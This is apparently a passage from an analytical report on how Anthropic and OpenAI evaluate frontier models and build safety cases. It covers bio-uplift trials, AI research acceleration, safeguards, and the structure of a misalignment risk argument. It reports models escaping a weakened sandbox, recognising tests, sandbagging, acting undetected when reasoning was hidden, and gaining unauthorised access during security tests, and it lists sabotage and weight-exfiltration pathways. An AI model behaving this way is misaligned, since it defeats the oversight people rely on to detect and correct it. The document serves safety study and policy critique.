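For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams of experts to attempt a substantial scientific task with the model's help. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes describe two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements, and give answers from 16 participants in each. The time limit was apparently 16 hours. Graders scored the teams' reports on feasibility, among other things. Anthropic presumably chose these subjects because they require some of the same skills as weapons work without anyone having to design something dangerous.

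| Measure | Result with Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days (8.4 for Opus 5.5) |
| Participants who said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without it | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages); 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Feasibility | No report to date above 3 out of 10 |

Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model saved about 13 days and made the work 7.5 times as fast. If the teams using Opus 5.5 also had 16 hours, the equivalent speedup for that model is 4.2 times.

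These are opinions about what would have happened without the model. A direct measurement would give the same task to similar teams that don't have it. Time saved is also an awkward measure of this danger, because a competent group willing to spend three weeks on the task doesn't need a model that shortens it to two days. CB-2 is more about whether the model lets experts do things they otherwise couldn't, and the feasibility score is more informative about that.

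Anthropic supports its negative verdict with the finding that Mythos 5.2 made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", although the model was highly capable at literature review and computational analysis. It cited papers that were only superficially relevant, overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work, and misjudged which technical details mattered.

The verdict is supported by the fact that experts used the model in this exercise and none of their reports scored above 3 for feasibility, even though an expert ought to be able to catch many of these mistakes. However, the teams had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, and Anthropic said these problems weren't necessarily due to the model's abilities. If they weren't, a group with better tools might get further, and the exercise understates what the model can do.

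### Where is the line?

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but he complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed its answer. In his view, the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", although he thinks most of its decisions are good. The estimated time rose by 79% between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 without changing the verdict. He isn't convinced that this method would catch a truly dangerous model in advance.

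Relying on judgement instead of a fixed cut-off is defensible. Nobody knows which feasibility score corresponds to a real weapon, so any cut-off would be partly arbitrary, and a developer could design its tests to stay below it. A cut-off would still be useful if the developer wrote it down before running the test, because outsiders could then see when the developer changed it.

Anthropic often reaches its verdict by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. For example, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 points out that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Comparison saves a lot of work, but a model that is weaker overall can be stronger in one dangerous field.

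When a new model is stronger, Anthropic lists what has changed since its last assessment of misalignment risk and considers whether its old conclusions still hold. Mowshowitz likes this format but worries that the company could dismiss each small change in turn until the original argument no longer holds. The ratings do sometimes change. Anthropic rated misalignment risk "very low" for Fable 5 and "low" for Mythos 5.2.

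### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 on its benchmark of known software vulnerabilities with the safeguards disabled, and the model rediscovered 81.3% of them, according to Help Net Security. This result measures the capability that the safeguards have to restrict. A customer using the ordinary product might get a very different result.

Readers need to see a model's results both with and without its safeguards. Suppose two models each complete 2% of a set of hacking tasks with safeguards on, but with safeguards off, one completes 3% and the other 80%. The weaker model remains fairly harmless even if its safeguards fail. The stronger one becomes dangerous if somebody finds a jailbreak, steals the weights or gets through customer vetting. Reporting only the 2% would hide this danger, while reporting only the 80% would make a well-protected product look as dangerous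 as an unprotected one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 calls Fable and Mythos two "configurations" of one model, so one test without safeguards covers both. Each configuration then needs its own test with the safeguards its customers will encounter.

Safeguards also change between releases. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. It said the safeguards were as robust as before. The drop could mean that the classifiers block fewer harmless requests, or that they let more harmful ones through. Only tests in which people try to defeat the active safeguards can show which.

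One objection to publishing results from tests run without safeguards is that they might help people misuse the model. They could show an attacker which model is most worth jailbreaking or stealing, and detailed results might reveal which steps of a weapons project the model does well. This objection is weak for overall cybersecurity scores, because Anthropic already uses them to promote Mythos, but it is stronger for detailed biology results. A developer could publish the overall result and show the details only to a government body or an outside tester, but the public would then have to trust whoever saw them.

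### Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

The threshold for AI research has proved harder to judge, because no ordinary benchmark measures how fast a whole company is progressing. Anthropic has tried asking its staff, and in the Opus 4.5 card, the heaviest users among them reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean above 3x, which Wijk suspected was inflated.

In May 2026 METR reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. The reviewers also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

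By October, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported an average gain of around 12x in informal Slack polls, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain is different from the company's.

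A simple model shows why. Suppose progress depends equally on research labour and on computation for experiments:

pace = labour^0.5 × computation^0.5

Assume that, with a fixed supply of chips, the company's pace grows with the square root of its researchers' productivity. If AI made every researcher four times as productive, the pace would only double, and a 12x gain would multiply it by about 3.5. The square root is an invented figure, but some limit of this kind is likely wherever researchers have to wait for experiments.

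Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, based his estimate on the amount of code produced rather than on surveys. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming each line was as good and as concise as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his modelling and conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output would raise the company's pace by only 41% in the model above.

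METR's main public evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's index gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts the model's score as

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* controls how sharply scores rise with capability. Plotting *C* against time makes it possible to compare the slope before and after a given date. Mowshowitz says that a five-point rise in AECI roughly doubles a model's chance of success on a given task. (Strictly, this has to mean the odds, since a 60% chance can't double.)

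The estimated speed-up has risen with each recent report. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put it at 1.5x or more in the Opus 5.5 card. The figure in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7x. On 5 November METR reported that AECI had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. Its broader judgement was that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservation that the figure could be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually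 slow. The figure could also be too low if further automation speeds up research again.

METR's 1.9x estimate describes the company's progress across a series of models, rather than measuring Mythos 5.2 itself. The series includes three unreleased models that METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, and Model 4 finished training in September or October. METR's estimate was higher than the Haiku card's because it included these newer models. A card that covered only released models would therefore tend to lag behind the acceleration it was meant to detect.

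In the November card, Anthropic said it believed that internal use of Mythos 5.2 did not double its overall research progress. Mowshowitz disagrees and regards the threshold as already met. He cites an estimate of 1.88x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 refits of the trend gave 2x or more. He argues that Anthropic can't confidently rule out a doubling on this evidence. Based on her reading of the report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold.

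The verdict depends partly on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If the total speed-up is *m* and AI accounts for a share *s* of the increase, AI alone multiplies the pace by 1 + *s*(*m* − 1). METR estimated this share at about 80%, with great uncertainty.

| Total speed-up | AI's part if its share is 60% | If 80% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.30x | 1.40x | 1.50x |
| 1.9x | 1.54x | 1.72x | 1.90x |
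| 2.8x | 2.08x | 2.44x | 2.80x |

If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, the total would have to reach 2.25x for AI's part to reach 2x. That is near the top of the interval Mowshowitz cites, so his 32 refits overstate the chance that AI alone had doubled the pace, but it is well within METR's wider interval. The public figures make a doubling from AI alone less likely than not, but they don't rule it out.

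The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced in an update to its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies where Anthropic would "observe or expect" the specified acceleration. The company said it had based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

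This is compatible with the verdict in the card, since one statement concerned the use of Mythos 5.2 and the other the company's future. But anyone who read only the card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position. Mowshowitz also suggests that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it below 2x. His evidence is that the early version METR had was better at AI research, but that could have other explanations.

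Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic used its right to redact METR's report of about 100 pages to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He added that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though by how much was "hard to say exactly", and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

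The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to models and free tokens. The team had some disagreements about the findings.

### Models that suspect a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves roughly the same way when tested as it does otherwise. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have remarked more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be in a test, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It expects the problem to grow as models become more capable, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*.

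One of Anthropic's safety tests shows what is at stake. The company put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The models used files or credentials from outside the sandbox at these rates:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
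| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 21% to 3.1% may be a real improvement, or it may be partly due to Mythos 5.2 recognising the scenarios as tests and holding back. If Mythos 5.2 had the same underlying tendency to escape as Mythos 5.1, it would have had to hold back in about 85% of the cases where it would otherwise have escaped. That seems a lot for recognition alone to explain. But even if it held back in only half of such cases, its true rate would be 6.2%, twice the measured one.

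Capability tests have a similar weakness, because a model that recognised a test of dangerous skills might deliberately do badly, which testers call *sandbagging*. Sandbagging can make rule-out evidence worthless, because a low score may not show what the model can do. It does little harm to rule-in evidence, since a working exploit demonstrates the skill whether or not the model suspected a test.

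This problem particularly affects Anthropic's tests of covert action. In several of them, Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier Claude models at acting undetected, especially when its reasoning was hidden from oversight. Anthropic concluded that the model's absolute performance on the newest tests was still low enough to support the claim that people would notice harmful actions in high-stakes situations. But a model that was good at concealment would also be better able to hide that skill, so a low score is less reassuring here than on a chemistry test.

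Anthropic therefore uses other evidence: monitoring during training, outside testing, reviews of transcripts from internal use, and interpretability research, which examines the computations inside a model. The transcripts are useful because they record real work, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But they come from Anthropic's staff, who may use the model quite differently from the general public.

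## What does a safety case have to show?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Regulators of dangerous industries had traditionally checked whether a design followed the rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without working out whether its plant was safe. Buhl and colleagues describe the safety case as the alternative that emerged. The company has to argue that the risk is acceptable, and someone else reviews the argument before anyone acts on it. Aerospace, defence and self-driving car companies now write safety cases.

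### The parts of the argument

Suppose a developer wants to sell a small coding tier to the public and believes that the model is too weak to help with a catastrophic cyberattack. In outline, its safety case might look like this:

| Part | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Scope | This model, with these tools and this maximum inference budget, on general sale for one year |
| Top claim | Selling it keeps the annual chance of a catastrophic cyberattack below a stated limit |
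| Sub-claims | The model fails at a step every such attack needs; testers tried as hard as a capable attacker would; an attacker can't easily get that step done some other way |
| Evidence | Test results with token limits and numbers of attempts; reports from outside testers; a forecast of how much better software could improve the model |
| Doubts | The model held back during testing; somebody builds a better harness; an attacker combines this model with a stronger one |

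If the developer later doubles the inference budget, the model falls outside the safety case's scope and the argument may no longer hold. The illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

Safety engineers sometimes call doubts about a safety case *defeaters*. A defeater can concern the evidence, for example if a bug in the test made the model fail. It can also concern the reasoning, for example if the tests worked correctly but measured a skill that attackers don't need.

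Developers can easily leave out the reasoning that connects their evidence to their claims. Feakins and colleagues found a published framework for AI cyber risk in which no argument linked the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams, using a standard such as Goal Structuring Notation, partly because a missing step is easier to spot in a diagram than in a long document.

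### Inability, safeguards and trust

Most arguments for the safety of an AI model are one of three kinds. An *inability argument* holds that the model can't cause the harm even if someone tries to make it do so. This requires evidence that the model's capabilities fall below a threshold, which is hard to provide in a capability report, and a justification for that threshold. The great advantage of an inability argument is that it doesn't depend on who has the model, so it still applies if someone steals the weights.

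As models become more capable, developers lose this argument one field at a time, so one model can need different arguments for different harms. OpenAI could no longer use it for cybersecurity once it concluded that GPT-6 Astra was at its Critical level. Anthropic still uses it for novel biological weapons because it judged that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2.

A developer can also keep relying on an inability argument by changing the threshold. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in the summer of 2026. According to the Russian news report *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the old wording covered models that significantly help malicious actors, while the new wording covers only models that can functionally replace scarce human expertise. The new threshold may well be better, but a safety case that relies on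 it has to explain why models just below it are safe enough.

In a *safeguards argument*, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but claims that refusals, classifiers, customer vetting or monitoring will prevent it. The developer needs results from people who tried to defeat the safeguards and evidence that the safeguards are running wherever people use the model.

Anthropic discovered in April 2026 that it had failed at the latter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on some of the company's traffic since it introduced them in May 2025. The affected traffic came from platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. There were about 50,000 of these contractors, according to the Russian report. A setting intended for Anthropic's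 own staff had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. The company found no clear malicious use, so there may have been no harm. But no amount of testing the classifiers against jailbreaks would have revealed the problem, and Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report.

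A shared fault like this can let many more harmful requests through. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, one request in a thousand gets past all three. If a common fault also disables all three 2% of the time, about 21 in a thousand do. A fourth safeguard would barely help if the same fault disabled it too.

In a *trust argument*, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm and might get past the safeguards, but won't try. The argument mainly covers what a model might do on its own initiative, because somebody who stole the weights could retrain the model and remove its good behaviour. The evidence comes from how the model behaves in realistic situations, what its developer knows about its training, and attempts to read its internal computations. This evidence is hard to gather because the developer wants to know what the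 model would do when it isn't being observed. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

In practice, a developer may need all three kinds at once, as in the first part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The 186-page report appeared in redacted form on 14 August and covers models that existed by 15 July. Its part on misalignment is closer to a formal safety case than its parts on AI research and on chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part developed from a practice run the previous autumn, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concluded that the risk from the company's models at the time was very low but not negligible.

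The danger is that a model with access to an organisation's systems might, on its own initiative, use that access in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model could hold back on safety research or sabotage it, plant hidden flaws in code or in training data to help later models, escape with a copy of its weights, keep running inside the company without permission, or undermine the work of other AI developers or the decisions of governments.

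Anthropic splits the risk into kinds of misalignment and breaks each one down in roughly this way:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if nothing stopped it × share of that harm that nothing stops

*Known* misalignment is bad behaviour that Anthropic has already seen. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it would affect the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, and *context-dependent* if only particular situations would bring it out. The ratings are as follows:

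| Kind | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stopped it | Share that nothing stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low for chance and harm together (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

**Claim 1** is not in the table because it supports most of the other claims. The claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If the models are bad at hiding what they do, and Anthropic has not caught them doing anything catastrophic, that is good evidence that they aren't trying to.

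**Claim 2** is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic considers the bad behaviour it has seen concerning but not catastrophic, and thinks the models were mostly trying too hard to complete their tasks. It makes an exception for sandbagging, which is inherently hard to detect.

The strength of this claim depends on how thoroughly the company has looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth, from January, was found only in August, when staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The test environment had told Claude that it was in a simulation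 with no internet access, which makes these cases weaker evidence of bad intentions. Still, in September the company had not yet assessed a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported involving Mythos 5, one of the two main models the argument covers.

**Claim 3** is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence:

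- It has not found such misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways.
- When it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice. (It became less confident about this line after the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.)
- It thinks the training of these particular models was unlikely to produce misalignment that didn't show up during training.
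- Its alignment tests gave misalignment many opportunities to appear.

Anthropic rates some of these lines as making hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. This is legitimate if the lines are independent. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 20% suspicion and each line divides the odds by three. Four independent lines bring the suspicion down to 0.3%. But every line assumes that Anthropic would notice the misalignment if it were there. If that assumption is wrong, the four together might be worth little more than one, and one line leaves the suspicion at 7.7%. (These figures are invented.)

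**Claim 4** extends the same reasoning to misalignment that appears only in particular situations. The evidence is weaker because a test can easily miss a rare trigger. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe in any of the eight ways, and that current models aren't capable enough to do so.

**Claim 5** is that Anthropic is likely to stop catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For reversible harm inside the company, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many would happen where Anthropic monitors, that the monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then deal with the problem. If monitoring had a 40% chance of catching each attempt, it would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. This reasoning doesn't work when the first successful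 attempt does irreversible damage, so Anthropic argues separately about irreversible harm. It also has separate arguments for sandbagging, which may leave no distinct attempts to catch, and for use by customers.

**Claim 6** concerns pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Anthropic says only that it is "somewhat likely" to stop the harm in this case. The usual defences would be much less reliable if a model were working against the company everywhere, including in its safety research.

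**Claim 7** is that the list of dangers is complete enough. Anthropic's argument is essentially that it thought carefully and these were the possibilities it came up with. **Claim 8** is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic argues that planting such a flaw unnoticed would be difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. Claims 6, 7 and 8 together take up about three pages, while Claim 1 takes up about nine.

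### Which claims carry the conclusion?

Claim 1 matters most, because its failure would raise several of the other numbers at the same time. The figures below are invented, and harm is in expected catastrophes per year. Each product follows the formula above, except that the context-dependent row starts from chance and harm combined:

| Kind | If models hide badly | If models hide well |
|---|---|---|
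| Known | 1 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002 | 1 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.005 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.001 | 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
| Total | 0.0017 | 0.031 |

No single input to the products rises by more than a factor of ten, but the total rises by a factor of 18. Claim 3 is the next most important. Pervasive misalignment could do enormous harm, and Anthropic is only moderately confident of stopping it, so the reassurance depends almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely to exist.

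Claim 1 is an inability argument. Claims 2 to 4 are mostly about trust and Claims 5 and 6 mostly about safeguards, but the evidence for them is much weaker if models can hide what they are doing. So although Anthropic gives many reasons for its conclusion, the whole case, like an inability argument, weakens as models become more capable. In the company's November tests, Mythos 5.2 was often better than its predecessors at acting undetected, which suggests that this is already happening.

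Anthropic concedes a good deal of this. Its section on limitations has four headings, and each one threatens an important claim:

| What Anthropic concedes might be true | Claims it would weaken |
|---|---|
| Models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes | Claim 1, and most of the others through it |
| Capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow | Claim 3, which reasons from earlier models |
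| Models recognise tests more often than it believes | Claims 1, 3 and 4, which use test results |
| Context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it expects | Claims 4 and 5 |

The concern about tests also applies to monitoring. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic admits its models may understand its oversight better than its researchers think. That knowledge could help a model both behave well in tests and avoid detection afterwards, so testing and monitoring are not fully independent protections.

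Anthropic rated this risk "low" overall, up from "very low" in February. That rating seems defensible given the evidence for the models of July 2026. The argument gives much less reason to expect the same rating for a model that is clearly better at concealment.

### Two models, one argument

The argument is mainly about two models: Mythos 5 and an unreleased one that Anthropic calls Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall but weaker in some areas. Anthropic covers its other models in about a page. Weaker models should be worse at hiding and at causing harm, so an argument that holds for the strongest models should also hold for the rest, if Anthropic trained them similarly and monitors them at least as well. The argument might not cover a small, weak model that nobody monitors.

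METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant the report's conclusion to apply to future models within a specified scope. Such an argument saves the developer from starting again with every release. It also depends heavily on the scope, because somebody has to decide whether each new model still falls within it.

### What the redactions hide

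The public can't read the whole argument. In an earlier document on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it removed text if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Technical staff could read the full version, and Anthropic promised it to some outside reviewers. In the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic removed one appendix entirely, including its title, so readers can't tell what it was about.

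The most specific public criticism of the August version's omissions comes from Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave access to internal documents and asked to assess whether the report was honest. According to the Russian account, the model's review described the report as mostly candid but said one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed. It also noted that the public version left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A model's review of an argument about its own trustworthiness can't provide much reassurance, but Anthropic's acceptance of the criticism means that readers of the public version have an incomplete picture of the evidence behind at least one claim.

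Outside reviewers can partly make up for this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working from the report's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say Anthropic's feedback changed none of their conclusions. However, they relied only on the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer who sees only the report can find a gap in its reasoning, but has little chance of discovering an incident that the developer left out or didn't know about.

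METR had much more access when it reviewed the part on AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A safety case's conclusion can therefore hold even when one of its supporting statements is doubtful, so readers need to know how much the conclusion depends on that statement.

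In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that reading it made him somewhat more positive about the company because it disclosed alarming things it didn't have to, provided it isn't silently leaving out the worst of them.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A developer may need a safety case before it has a model to test. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on making a safety case for a training run. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it is still working towards. It acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

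The technical guidelines cover containment, monitoring, measurements of alignment during the run, and checks on the training data and the software that grades the model's work. The operational guidelines include written dissents, in which staff set out in advance how the run might go wrong, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI also wants to be able to pause a run or return to an earlier version of the model, and to investigate the causes of any misalignment it finds.

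Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that OpenAI lists the risks one by one. Such a list protects only against the dangers on it, so the developer also needs something like Anthropic's Claim 7 to argue that nothing important is missing. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. If the record contains only successful misbehaviour, a model that often tries to misbehave can look well-behaved because its safeguards work.

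OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the safety argument changes as a model moves towards release. During research, OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, so it keeps the model isolated, without live internet access, and monitors it closely. As access widens, first to employees and then to customers, OpenAI can rely less on isolation, so it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

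In effect, OpenAI starts with a safeguards argument and gradually replaces part of it with a trust argument. This order makes sense because evidence for trust takes time to collect, and isolation provides that time. The review at each stage must show that the new evidence is strong enough to replace the protection OpenAI is about to remove. OpenAI says that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, so it is unclear how often either does.

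On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed that developers across the industry demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first test would be whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

A company can write a safety case for internal use without publishing it. OpenAI's November post lists safety cases among its new processes. In April 2025, OpenAI had already introduced separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, which its advisory group reviews before recommending whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Together, these reports could supply much of the evidence for a safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind also refers to safety cases in its safety framework. None of this shows that OpenAI, Google DeepMind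 or Meta has published a full safety case for a named model.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. The usual justification for using safety cases in AI is that they have worked in dangerous industries. The group argues that this justification fails if AI developers drop the techniques those industries use.

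Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. In established practice, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. Much of the literature on AI safety cases concentrates on deployment, when the developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines. Engineers test engines, for example by simulating bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because design decisions reduced the chance of failure, and the tests are only one part of the argument.

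The guidelines OpenAI published later in 2026 address part of this complaint because they start before training and cover the data and grading that shape a model. Anthropic's Claim 3 also includes an argument about how it trained the models. But an aerospace engineer can usually explain why a thicker blade is less likely to break, while AI developers have much less theory connecting a training choice to how the model will behave a year later. This is why they rely so heavily on tests, and why "we made careful decisions" is a weaker argument for them than for an engine maker.

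Other critics doubt the method itself. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The worry is reasonable, because an employee whose job is to argue that a model is safe has an incentive to stop looking once the argument seems good enough. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long known this failure as "paper safety", and that developers making a proper case gather evidence about risks throughout development instead of defending a decision at the end. Bowen and colleagues objected that under British military standards from 1997, a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues respond that British defence practice requires the assessment to continue until the equipment is retired.

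One proposed remedy for one-sidedness is a *risk case*, in which somebody argues as strongly as possible that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, because its inventors meant it to replace the safety case, and because Britain's Ministry of Defence, among others, considered and rejected the idea. OpenAI's written dissents are a milder version. They seem worth having in a company where the people who approve a model also benefit from its release.

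There is also little direct evidence that safety cases improve safety. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and note that such evidence is hard to obtain. Major accidents are rare, and nobody can run the same nuclear plant with and without a safety case. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but they also write them, which may bias their view.

### Can a safety case keep up with the technology?

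Buhl and colleagues see flexibility as one of the main advantages of safety cases. A rule that names a particular test or safeguard may be out of date within a year, whereas a safety case lets the developer use whatever methods suit the system, as long as it can defend them. The drawback is that claims such as "these safeguards are sufficient" call for judgement. An outsider needs much more expertise and access to check whether a company's argument is sound than to check whether it ran a required test.

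Some AI researchers have suggested gradually turning good arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues object that this would give up the flexibility that made safety cases attractive. But fixed standards would be easier to enforce against a developer that writes persuasive but empty arguments, so the choice depends partly on how good the reviewers are.

Keeping up with new models is difficult under either approach. Anthropic's August report appeared 30 days after the last date it covered, and the company had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. Feakins and colleagues propose that developers keep one case up to date throughout a system's life. The safety margin in Buhl and colleagues' sketch also helps, because a case that allows for a year of improvement doesn't expire with every update. The margin works only if capabilities improve fairly smoothly, and Anthropic lists among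 its limitations that they may change suddenly as models grow.

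## Does every tier need its own report and safety case?

Anthropic's August risk report needed only about a page for the company's weaker models, and a developer that sells four tiers has good reason to want a similar shortcut when it releases the smaller ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. In every dangerous field, the smaller tier can do no more than the larger one, whatever inference budget a user buys.
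2. The smaller tier's safeguards are at least as strong.
3. People use the two tiers in comparable ways and in comparable numbers.
4. The developer has shown that the larger tier is safe enough to sell.
5. So the smaller tier is safe enough too.

How much separate documentation a smaller tier needs depends on why the larger tier is safe. If the larger tier is too weak to cause a catastrophe, a weaker tier is too, and its safeguards and users hardly matter. If the larger tier is safe because of its classifiers, a smaller tier without them may be more dangerous. If the larger tier is safe because it behaves well, the argument for the smaller tier also depends on that tier behaving equally well.

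### Weaker at what, and with how many tokens?

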